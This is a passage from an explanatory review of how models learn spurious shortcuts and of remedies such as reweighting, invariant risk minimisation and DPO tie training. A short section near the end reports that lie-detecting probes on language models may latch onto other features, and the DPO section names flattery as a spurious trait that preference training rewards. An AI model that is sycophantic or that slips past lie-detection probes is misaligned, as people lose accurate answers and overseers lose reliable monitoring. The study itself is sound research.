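where π is the rare class's share and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With a 20% class and 200 features for 1,000 examples, that is 7 instead of 4. If δ is above 2π, no weight is large enough to equalise the errors.

Their formulas also show why weighting beats discarding examples. In this case, weighting is as good as 640 balanced examples, using the formula 4nq(1 − q) from the hospital example, while discarding leaves 400. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart, the error rate is 5.5% with weighting and 9.1% with discarding. The theory concerns rare classes, not rare combinations of label and shortcut, so the exact weights may not carry over to Waterbirds, but the advantage of keeping all the data should, because it comes from the effective number of examples.

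A newer method is to whiten the features before fitting the last layer. Holstege and colleagues found that this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any shortcut labels. When they combined it with refitting on balanced data, it still helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening removes the advantage of high-variance features, and balancing removes the correlation that makes the shortcut useful, so it makes sense that whitening adds little once the data are balanced.

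### When nobody has labelled the exceptions

Reweighting and balanced refitting both require someone to mark the examples in which the shortcut fails. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) try to find those examples automatically. They prove that in the first steps of training a two-layer network, a shortcut's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its strength and to how much more often it appears with one label than the other. If the shortcut holds in a large enough majority of examples, the network's outputs for those examples separate early from its outputs for the rest. Their method groups the examples of each class by these early outputs, then samples the smaller groups more often.

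This replaces the labels with the assumption that the network learns the shortcut first. In Lin and colleagues' second digit dataset, colour was both the stronger input and the one the network should use. The smaller groups would be digits whose colour did not match the label, so sampling them more often would push the network away from colour.

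## Recovering the right weights by comparing environments

A hospital that cannot tell which records are exceptions to the shortcut can instead compare its records with those of another hospital. If one hospital's doctors write more reliable notes, the note's regression weight will differ between the two, while the relation between the blood measurement and recovery stays the same.

Each hospital's records then form a separate environment. Suppose hospital A is the one in the running example, where the doctors' scoring error has variance 0.25. At hospital B the doctors are less accurate and their error has variance 1, but nothing else differs.

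| Regression of y | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| On x alone | 1 | 1 |
| On s alone | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| On x and s | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Only the regression on x alone gives the same weight in both environments. This core-only predictor is an **invariant predictor**, which means it uses features for which the same weights are optimal in every environment.

The comparison needs a label showing where each record came from. Without it, Lin and colleagues' two opposite explanations would fit the data equally well. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that practitioners often destroy this information by shuffling data from different sources. For example, the people who built the standard collection of handwritten digits mixed the writers across the training and test sets to make the two sets alike.

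The labels aren't enough if the hospital still fits one model to all the records. With equal numbers of records from A and B, the average scoring variance is 0.625, so least squares gives the note a weight of 1/1.625, or about 0.62. Minimising the risk in the worse of the two hospitals doesn't fix this. Hospital B's risk is always at least as high as A's, so this method returns B's weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that such worst-case training generally amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' risks. For these two hospitals, minimising any such average gives the note a weight between 0.5 and 0.8.

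The environments also have to differ in the right way. Otherwise, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, a spurious feature can look invariant. If the doctors were equally accurate at both hospitals, the regression on x and s would give weights of 0.2 and 0.8 at both, and the comparison would seem to confirm the wrong model.

### Arjovsky and colleagues' example

In the hospitals, only the shortcut's noise changes. Arjovsky and colleagues' Example 1 instead changes the core feature and the noise in the target:

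- X₁ has variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

All the noise is Gaussian and independent. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

| Regression of Y | Weights | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On X₂ | σ²/(σ² + ½) | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| On X₁ and X₂ | 1/(σ² + 1) and σ²/(σ² + 1) | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

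The paper prints σ in these formulas where the algebra requires σ². Using the standard deviations would give X₂ weights of 0.76 and 0.82 in the joint regression instead of 0.91 and 0.95.

Pooling the two environments gives weights of 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that still works after any change to how X₁ or X₂ is generated, such as fixing X₂ at a million, and for any noise in Y up to some limit. Any nonzero weight on X₂ makes the worst-case risk unlimited, so the only acceptable weights are 1 on X₁ and 0 on X₂.

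Another approach, common in domain adaptation, is to look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. This would work for the two hospitals, because x has the same distribution in both and any combination that includes s does not. It fails on Example 1, because the variance of X₁ doubles. The only combination of X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution in both environments gives both features zero weight.

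### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turn the comparison into a statistical test. They assume that the target is a weighted sum of some set of inputs plus an error, with the same weights and error distribution in every environment. The error must also be independent of those inputs. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of the target meet these assumptions as long as nothing intervenes on the target itself.

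The method tests every subset of the inputs, keeps those that pass, and returns only the inputs that all the passing subsets share. With high probability, everything it returns belongs to the true set. In an example from gene-knockout experiments, one gene's activity varied more under the interventions than without them, so the empty set of predictors failed. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for a second gene's activity, so the set containing that second gene passed.

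With hospitals A and B, the set {x} passes, and both sets that include the note fail. But the empty set also passes, because recovery has a variance of 2 at both hospitals. The passing sets have no inputs in common, so the method returns none. If hospital B's patients also varied more in their blood measurements, recovery would vary more there too. The empty set would then fail, and the method would return x.

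*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the target and none of its direct or indirect effects. The smallest invariant set contains only the direct causes. The two hospitals can't satisfy both conditions, because the empty set is invariant there.

On Example 1, invariant causal prediction fails for a different reason. The correct model's error is the noise in Y, whose variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Because this variance differs, the test rejects the set {X₁}, even though its weight is 1 in both environments. Every other set fails too. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the test too strict, since noise levels often vary in real data. They also object that the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are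 about a million subsets. However, the method gives confidence statements, which the alternatives below mostly lack.

### Anchor regression and differences in risk

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) avoids the search by adding a penalty to least squares. An anchor is a variable that influences the others but is not influenced by any of them, such as the hospital label. With such labels, the method splits the squared error into the variation around each environment's mean error and the squares of those mean errors, then multiplies the squared mean errors by a constant γ.

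At γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. As γ grows, it approaches instrumental variables, a method economists use to estimate causal effects, which here pushes the mean error toward zero in every environment. The researchers prove that, for a linear model, the result has the lowest worst-case risk under shifts up to a size that γ sets. Unlike invariant causal prediction, anchor regression allows the anchor to affect the target directly. The researchers argue that the causal weights are too cautious when future shifts will be moderate.

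But the penalty uses only differences in means. In hospitals A and B every variable has mean 0, so every model has a mean error of 0 in both. Anchor regression therefore returns the pooled weights, 0.38 and 0.62, for every value of γ.

Suppose hospital B's doctors also score every patient one point higher. After centring the pooled data, the mean note score is −0.5 at A and 0.5 at B, so the penalty is 0.25γb². The solution is

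b = 1/(1.625 + 0.25γ), a = 1 − b.

The note's weight is 0.24 at γ = 10 and 0.04 at γ = 100. The penalty behaves like adding noise to the note during training, except that the hospital didn't have to know which column was the shortcut.

Later methods use more than means. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends anchor regression to general changes in the noise, and Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models*, penalise the difference in risk between a disturbed environment and an undisturbed one. Hospital B's risk exceeds hospital A's by 0.75b², so their formula gives

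b = 1/(1.625 + 0.375γ), a = 1 − b.

This works without any shift in the means. When γ is above 1, the objective gives hospital A's risk a negative weight, which was missing from worst-case training, and this takes b below the limit of 0.5. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) lists a 2024 method called negative weight distributionally robust optimization.

On Example 1, however, penalising differences in risk does the opposite of what Arjovsky and colleagues want. A model that copies X₂ has a risk of 1 in both environments, while the model that uses only X₁ has risks of 10 and 20. As γ grows, the weights move towards 0 on X₁ and 1 on X₂. Risk extrapolation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes, also penalises differences between the environments' risks, so it pushes the weights in the same direction.

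Copying X₂ is a good strategy by Kennerberg and Wit's own standard. Their method prepares for stronger versions of the disturbances in the training data, which here means more variation in X₁ and Y, and this strategy protects well against that. Copying X₂ fails only if the way X₂ is generated changes. Example 1's training data contains no sign of such a change, so the analyst has to decide whether to guard against it.

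### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method, **invariant risk minimisation** (IRM), drops the requirement that the errors have the same distribution. It looks for a representation (a set of features computed from the inputs) for which the same final weights are optimal in every environment. Among the predictors that meet this condition, it chooses the one with the lowest total training risk.

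For linear models, their Theorem 4 reduces this to a simple test. A predictor f = ax + bs passes if multiplying its predictions by a constant cannot lower its risk in any environment. The pooled weights fail because multiplying their predictions by 1.10 would lower the risk at hospital A, and multiplying them by 0.92 would lower it at hospital B.

The best multiplier is 1 when the error is uncorrelated with the prediction, so that E[f(y − f)] = 0. The rest is algebra:

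1. Substituting s = x + e + h gives f = (a + b)x + be + bh, with an error of (1 − a − b)x + (1 − b)e − bh.
2. Because x, e and h are independent, only products of matching terms remain. The condition is (1 − a − b)(a + b) + (1 − b)b = Var(h)b².
3. The left side is the same at both hospitals. The right side is 0.25b² at A and b² at B, and these are equal only if b = 0.
4. The condition is now (1 − a)a = 0, so a is 0 or 1.
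5. The risk is 2 with a = 0 and 1 with a = 1, so IRM chooses the core-only predictor.

With records from hospital A alone, the weights that satisfy the condition in step 2 form an ellipse. The least-squares weights of 0.2 and 0.8 lie on it and have the lowest risk, so IRM would give the same weights as ERM.

IRM also solves Example 1. There the left side of the condition is multiplied by σ² and the right side is b². Since σ² takes two values, both sides must be zero, which again leaves weights of 1 and 0.

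### The penalty that people use in practice

Checking whether the final weights are optimal means solving a second optimisation problem inside the search for a representation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called IRMv1. For each environment, it adds a penalty to the risk equal to λ times the square of a slope. The slope is the rate at which the risk changes when the predictions are multiplied by a number close to 1. In the hospital example, the slope is −2E[f(y − f)], which is zero when the condition above holds.

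The table gives the best weights for hospitals A and B and the excess test risk when the note is blank or reversed. The reversed notes have the same scoring variance as hospital A's notes.

| λ | Weight on x | Weight on s | Zero | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.46 |
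| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.20 |

The weight on x recovers quickly, but the weight on the note declines slowly. When λ is large, halving the note's weight takes a penalty about eight times as strong, because the two hospitals' conditions differ by only 0.75b² and squaring them gives a penalty on b⁴, which is tiny when b is small.

A strong penalty also makes training harder. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result can depend on where training starts. Predicting 0 for everyone always satisfies the condition, and with λ at 1,000, gradient descent from zero weights gets stuck near that predictor because every path to the better solution first makes the objective worse. Starting from the pooled weights avoids the problem in this example.

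Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled each picture by whether the digit was at least 5, then flipped 25% of the labels. The colour did not match the label in 20% of pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test time.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
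| ERM on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No model that ignores colour could do better than 75%, so IRMv1 came fairly close. But *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) notes that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1, but not for ERM, partly by accuracy on the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared loss, IRMv1 still did much better than ERM. However, if they had selected the IRMv1 run with the best training objective, they would have got a model that did notably worse at test time than always predicting 0.

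### More shortcuts than environments

Comparing two hospitals is enough to expose one note as a shortcut, but may not be enough for two. Suppose each patient also has a nurse's note, written at the end of the month like the doctor's. At hospital A the doctor's scoring variance is 0.25 and the nurse's is 1, and at hospital B these are reversed. The average of the two notes then has a scoring variance of (0.25 + 1)/4 = 0.3125 at both hospitals. Regressing recovery on the blood measurement and this average gives weights of 0.24 and 0.76 at both, with a risk of 0.24. IRM would select this predictor over the core-only one, whose risk is 1. A third hospital where both notes had high scoring variance would reveal the problem.

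Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a binary label with Gaussian features and unlimited data, every nontrivial linear solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the shortcuts if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, if the environments' vectors of average shortcut values are linearly independent, some solution satisfies the condition, uses the shortcuts and has a lower training risk than the best predictor that ignores them. Such a solution can even use only the shortcuts.

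The earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues doesn't establish what happens with too few environments. It also requires more environments, and far more when the inputs greatly outnumber the underlying features, as pixels do in a picture. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The requirement and the experimental result could both be right, since an experiment with one designed shortcut has few dimensions to eliminate. A photograph's background probably has many such dimensions, and few datasets have hundreds of labelled environments.

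Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that ignores the shortcuts wherever their values are typical of the training environments and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data are typical, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently different environment, almost no examples are typical of training, so the predictor fails just as ERM does. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training would find it.

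### A case where IRMv1 does worse than ERM

Adding environments doesn't always help. Kamath and colleagues study a label, a core feature and a shortcut that are each 1 or −1. The core feature differs from the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the shortcut differs from it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Agreement, measured as the average product with the label as in Li's example, is 0.8 for the core feature. For the shortcut, this agreement is ρ, which is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second.

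For a predictor with weight a on the core feature and b on the shortcut, the condition E[f(y − f)] = 0 becomes

0.8a − a² − b² + ρb(1 − 1.6a) = 0.

The condition can hold for both values of ρ only if b(1 − 1.6a) is zero. This happens if b = 0, as in the hospital, or if a = 0.625, which makes b either 0.33 or −0.33. In the second case ρ drops out, so weights of 0.625 and 0.33 pass the test in every possible environment. They also have a lower training risk than the core feature alone, so a very strong IRMv1 penalty leads to them.

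ERM gives the shortcut a weight of only 0.25. When the shortcut is wrong 90% of the time, half the mean squared error is 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution, 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the core feature alone. Strengthening the penalty therefore increases reliance on the shortcut in this example.

The full definition of IRM would exclude this solution because it requires the average label to be the same in every environment for each value of the representation. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. The extra solutions exist only when the core feature is wrong less than about 15% of the time, so they did not appear with the original coloured digits, where 25% of labels were flipped. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits with the new error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, although the theory predicts that it would do worse.

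Even the full definition of IRM can select the wrong predictor. In another of their examples, two inputs each give an invariant predictor, but the risk of one predictor depends on the environment. If that risk is low in the training environments, IRM selects that predictor, although the other has the lower worst-case risk.

### Sensitivity to sampling

These results all assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the invariant relation differs slightly between environments by chance. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by making the core feature wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time in three environments, instead of exactly 25% in each. With an exact constraint, the only solution left was to predict 0 for everything.

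In the hospital example, suppose the regression on x alone gives 0.98 at hospital A and 1.02 at hospital B, a typical gap with 1,250 records from each. If the other sample averages equal their true values, the best predictor that exactly satisfies the condition at both hospitals has weights of about 0.91 on x and 0.21 on the note. If the gap goes the other way, the only solutions predict close to 0, and none are near the core-only predictor. The cause is the same 0.75b² as before. When b is small, the two conditions barely differ, so an error of a few hundredths is enough to cancel the difference.

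A moderate penalty allows for some of this error. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ should grow with the number of records at a suitable rate, but they knew of no principled way to choose λ. Validation on familiar data would favour λ = 0, for the same reason that it favours the note.

### A test on text classification

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRMv1 in a setting close to the linear theory. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. ERM and IRMv1 therefore differed only in the training objective.

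They built shortcuts in three ways. In the first, the label determined which marker word, such as "moon" or "sun", they inserted throughout the text. In the second, a hidden variable affected both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected examples so that some existing property of the text matched the label. Each shortcut's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed at test time. For example, the marker word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test set.

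The table gives test accuracy when the shortcut is reversed, first for ERM and then for IRMv1. Random guessing would score 25% on news topics and 50% on the other two tasks.

| Source of the shortcut | Helpful book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
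| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 was better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data it was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse, as expected of a model that doesn't use a useful input. The improvement tended to be larger when the shortcut's strength differed more between the environments. Two environments were enough despite the 768 inputs, perhaps because each test had a single designed shortcut.

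The researchers chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which a hospital would not have. They report that every value they tried consistently beat ERM, but in their table of the search, which averages over different strengths of the shortcut, ERM is ahead in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise where the shortcut came from a hidden common cause. The advantage over ERM in the main results for this kind of shortcut may therefore depend on the shortcut's strength.

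They also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the association between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the association. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. The gains were larger for similar professions, where the text is less informative. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, but this is still worse than guessing.

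The benefit was smallest when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Across all test reviews, IRMv1 was less accurate than ERM, at 70.4% compared with 73.9%. With λ = 10, it was slightly more accurate than ERM, at 74.5%, but it relied more on the names than with λ = 100.

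Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier studies of IRM on language tasks, which had mixed results. IRM had no consistent advantage on a broad benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias. Building such environments requires some idea of what the shortcut is, but comparing environments was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

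## Evidence from deep regression, language-model probes and preference training

Most of the network experiments so far have tested classifiers, but the hospital predicts a number. A predicted number can be slightly or badly wrong, so regression shows how strongly a shortcut affects each prediction.

### Networks that predict a number

In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a classifier and a regression network the same kind of shortcut. The classifier identified handwritten digits, and the regression network estimated the angle of a rotated 2. The background in both datasets was red, blue or green, and in training each colour appeared mostly with one range of digits or angles. The test pictures included every combination of colour and range equally often.

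The classifier's errors were nearly all-or-nothing. Once a digit was outside the usual range for its background, its distance from that range made no difference. The regression network's error, however, grew smoothly as the true angle moved away from the usual angles for that colour.

A linear model would behave the same way. Suppose it gives weight b to the typical angle for the colour and 1 − b to the angle visible in the digit. Its error is then b times the difference between the two angles. With b = 0.3, the error is 6° for a digit 20° from the typical angle and 18° for one 60° away. A classifier like Li's uses only the sign of the weighted sum, so its output flips when the sum crosses zero instead of changing gradually.

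The linear account is less useful for explaining why the network uses colour at all. The angle is fully visible, so colour adds no information, and unpenalized least squares with unlimited data would ignore it. The limited sample or the path of gradient descent seems a more likely cause. The network also stayed accurate in some ranges with few training examples, which the linear account doesn't predict.

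Xu and colleagues then used four real datasets. They divided each target's range into bins and counted the training examples for every combination of bin and shortcut value. The table gives ERM's average absolute error by that count.

| Task | Shortcut | Over 100 | 20–100 | Under 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from a face, in years | Race | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Temperature from a webcam picture, in degrees | Camera | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
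| Poverty index from a satellite image | Country | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Run time of a program, in milliseconds | Programming language | 165 | 269 | 530 | – |

Reliance on the shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would a lack of data. Even a network that could not detect race would have seen few very old faces. The table is therefore weaker evidence than the coloured digits, where the researchers controlled the correlation.

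Weighting each example by the inverse of its frequency raised the overall error on three of the four tasks, including from 7.39 to 8.42 years on the age task. Using the square root of those weights lowered the error on three of the four. Strong weights reduce the effective number of examples, as they did in the hospital example, so a partial correction can work better than a full one.

Another method trained the network's features to carry no information about the shortcut. It raised the error on all four tasks, though only slightly for run times. If some cameras are in colder places, removing information about the camera from the features also removes some information about the temperature. Requiring features to have the same distribution in every environment failed for the same reason on Arjovsky and colleagues' example.

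Xu and colleagues' methods also reweight examples, but they first smooth the counts across nearby target values and across similar shortcut values. The better of their two basic versions lowered the overall error from 7.39 to 7.22 years for age and from 269 to 243 milliseconds for run time. Simpler methods did about as well on two tasks. Smoothing across ages alone gave an error of 7.23 years, and square-root weights were slightly better for temperature.

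### More data, with and without the shortcut

Tanaka and colleagues also tested the effect of extra data in their experiment with search algorithms, where stretching the problems cut the explained variance from 85% to 23%. Doubling the training set with new problems of the same kind hardly helped. On several other kinds of stretching, the model explained 24% of the variance before and no more than 27% after. Adding the same number of stretched copies instead raised the figure to 58%, even though none of the copies used those kinds of stretching. But the copies also lowered the explained variance from 85% to 75% on the original problems, where the shortcut was informative.

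The researchers also computed the features from the ranks of the values rather than the values, so stretching the values doesn't change the features. The model then explained 66% of the variance on both sets, and adding new problems of the same kind raised this to 74%. As the learning curves for the hospital predict, more data improves a predictor that has no access to the shortcut but doesn't fix one that relies on it.

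With both versions of the features, the model scored 85% on the original problems and 25% on the stretched ones. A good core feature therefore does not protect the model while the shortcut still adds information, just as the blood measurement did not protect the hospital. Changing the learning method also made little difference. A random forest, which does not use gradient descent, fell from 83% to 17%.

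Real features seldom divide neatly into core and shortcut. Tanaka and colleagues note that the features that stretching alters also carry some information that remains valid. A model without any of these features explained only 45%, compared with 66% using ranks. For such features, removing the unreliable part is better than removing the whole column.

The remedies failed when the stretching also changed the target. Some search algorithms use the values and not just their order, so stretching changes which algorithm performs best. No version of the features then predicted the stretched problems better than a constant guess unless training included stretched copies. With those copies, the best result was 16%. The hospital's remedies have the same limit because they all assume that the relation between x and y doesn't change.

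The comparison between 23% and 45% also depends on the 24 functions that generated the problems. When the researchers allowed for a different choice of functions, the 95% interval for the difference was −10 to 62 percentage points. The interval for the drop from 85% was still well above zero.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a regression fitted to a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce. For example, a probe might predict a person's birth year from a language model's activations after the model processes the person's name. Researchers use probes to find where a network represents something, but accurate prediction doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe predicts. To test whether it does, they change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the network's output changes accordingly.

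Emneby and colleagues ran this test on two networks. The first is a small transformer that predicts the next symbol in sequences from a process with three hidden states, and the probe predicts the probability of each state. The second is Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and the probe predicts a person's birth year. For Llama, they replaced the component of one person's activations along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's.

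They compared least-squares and ridge probes with a direct search for the directions that work best in the intervention.

| Network | Method | Prediction error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Small transformer | Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
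| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Direct search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The least-squares probes predicted best, but changing the activations along their directions had almost no effect. For Llama, the error after intervening was 13.7, the same as without intervention.

This happens because, when directions are uncorrelated with each other, the least-squares weight on each is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. If a direction has standard deviation v and no real relation to a target of variance 1, its covariance with the target in a sample of n will be about v/√n by chance. Dividing by v² gives a weight of about 1/(v√n). With Llama's 8,000 prompts, that is 0.011 for a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and 1.1 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01.

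Both directions affect the probe's predictions equally, because the direction with smaller values has the larger weight. The probe's weight vector therefore points mostly along that direction, which the network may not use.

In Llama this looks largely like ordinary overfitting, similar to the 49 random columns in the hospital's table. When fitted to 80% of the prompts, the least-squares probe had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed. The small transformer is closer to the doctor's note. The researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so none of the covariance could be due to sampling. When they held some sequences back, the least-squares probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe, so validation would have chosen it even though it still had no effect on the output.

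### Why ridge helps here and hurts elsewhere

A ridge penalty improved these probes, but in the regression example it put weight on the nurse's triage score, which least squares ignores. In both cases, the penalty shrinks weights most along directions in which the inputs vary little. The regression needs such a direction to distinguish the blood measurement from the triage score, whereas in the probes these directions are the misleading ones.

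The doctor's note can show either behaviour, depending on its units. Suppose the hospital records the score in hundreds of points, which divides every value by 100. Least squares then gives weights of 0.2 on the blood measurement and 80 on the note, and makes the same predictions as before. Ridge regression with L = 0.1 gives weights of 0.91 and 0.11, so one point on the original scale moves the prediction by only 0.001. On the original scale, the same penalty gives weights of 0.22 and 0.76, which is little improvement on least squares.

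Choosing the penalty by prediction error can therefore make it too large or too small. In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the penalty that gives the best predictions is large enough to increase shortcut use. The small transformer predicts best with no penalty, which is too little. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention instead.

High variance is not enough to make a direction useful. The ridge probe gave little weight to Llama's highest-variance direction, which had a variance of 25,570, because the weight also depends on the covariance with birth year. The theory shows why least squares tends to pick unused directions, but it does not show that ridge must find the ones a network uses. The evidence that ridge finds them comes from these two networks.

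### Features that always agree in training

If two features agree in every training example, both fit the labels equally well. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, tested which one a classifier relies on. The experiments covered 37 features of text, such as its language, its use of jargon and whether it makes false claims. In one case, the classifier was trained to separate Spanish code from English prose. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code showed whether it had learned the language or the type of text.

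The researchers compared two features by the average log-odds that the classifier gave to one feature's answer over the other's when the two disagreed. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength, so that the difference between two strengths would match this measure, much as with chess ratings. For pairs left out of the fit, the stronger feature won 92.4% of the time when they fine-tuned the whole model and 96.5% of the time with linear probes.

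A linear model gives a reason to expect this for probes. Suppose the two features shift the activations by amounts m₁ and m₂ in separate directions. With a strong ridge penalty, the weights are proportional to the covariances with the label, and therefore to m₁ and m₂. When the features disagree, the output is proportional to m₁² − m₂², the difference between their squared strengths.

In the experiments, a feature's strength for probes closely followed how much it moved the activations. The link was weaker for fine-tuning, which can change the activations. The formula gives the same winning feature when the pairing between two features' values is reversed. In practice, reversing the pairing rarely changed the winner for probes but sometimes did under fine-tuning.

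Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a probe meant to detect lying could easily learn something else that accompanied it in the training examples. The details may be unreliable because AI tools ran most of the experiments and the researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong.

### Preference training as a regression

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common method for training language models on pairs of responses in which a judge has marked the better one. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO by treating a response's score as a weighted sum of its features. Core features determine how good the response is, while others, such as length or flattery, merely tend to accompany good responses in the training data.

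With one feature of each kind, let x and s be the winner's values minus the loser's. The score difference is m = ax + bs, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), leaving out a constant that scales m. When m is small, this loss is close to (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant. Training is then least squares with a target of 2 for every pair, and the normal equations are:

- E[x²]a + E[xs]b = 2E[x]
- E[xs]a + E[s²]b = 2E[s]

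Theorem 4.1 in the paper states that the irrelevant feature generically gets weight if winners have more of it on average or if it correlates with the core feature. Unlimited data does not remove this weight. The theorem assumes that the score differences stay small.

The word "generically" excludes an important case. Solving the equations gives b = 0 when E[s] = E[xs]E[x]/E[x²]. This happens if s is a multiple of x plus unrelated noise, as with the triage score. Both of the theorem's conditions then hold, but their effects cancel. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, conclude that preference training makes AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. This is too broad. By the paper's own equations, a feature must also help predict the winner beyond what the core features explain, as with the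 hospital's table.

### How tied pairs reduce the weight

The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the "winner" of each pair at random. The loss function stays the same.

Suppose the current weights give one response in a tied pair a score 1 higher than the other. The loss pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27 when the label agrees with this ranking, and narrower with a force of 0.73 when it disagrees. Over many random labels, the gap shrinks to zero, where the pushes balance on average. Because the two responses have the same core features, only changing the weight on the irrelevant feature can close the gap.

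Ties have x = 0 and an average s of zero, so they add only to the E[s²] term in the normal equations. They are therefore equivalent to a ridge penalty on b alone, much like adding noise to the doctor's note. For example, suppose the ordinary pairs have E[x] = E[s] = 0.5, E[x²] = E[s²] = 1 and E[xs] = 0.5.

| Share of ties | Average s² in ties | Weight on core feature | Weight on irrelevant feature |
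|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

Doubling the difference in s within each tied pair quadruples s², so a few ties with large differences can have a larger effect than many ties with small differences.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that random labels leave the bias in the ordinary pairs unchanged, so b shrinks but never reaches zero. Its method instead labels the added pairs so that their bias cancels the original bias. In the example, 25% of ties would be enough if their labelled winners scored 0.75 lower on s on average. This requires careful calculation, because overcorrecting would make the model avoid the feature.

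### Experiments with ties

Thornley and colleagues trained a neural network, then tested it on data in which the irrelevant features' correlations were reversed. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

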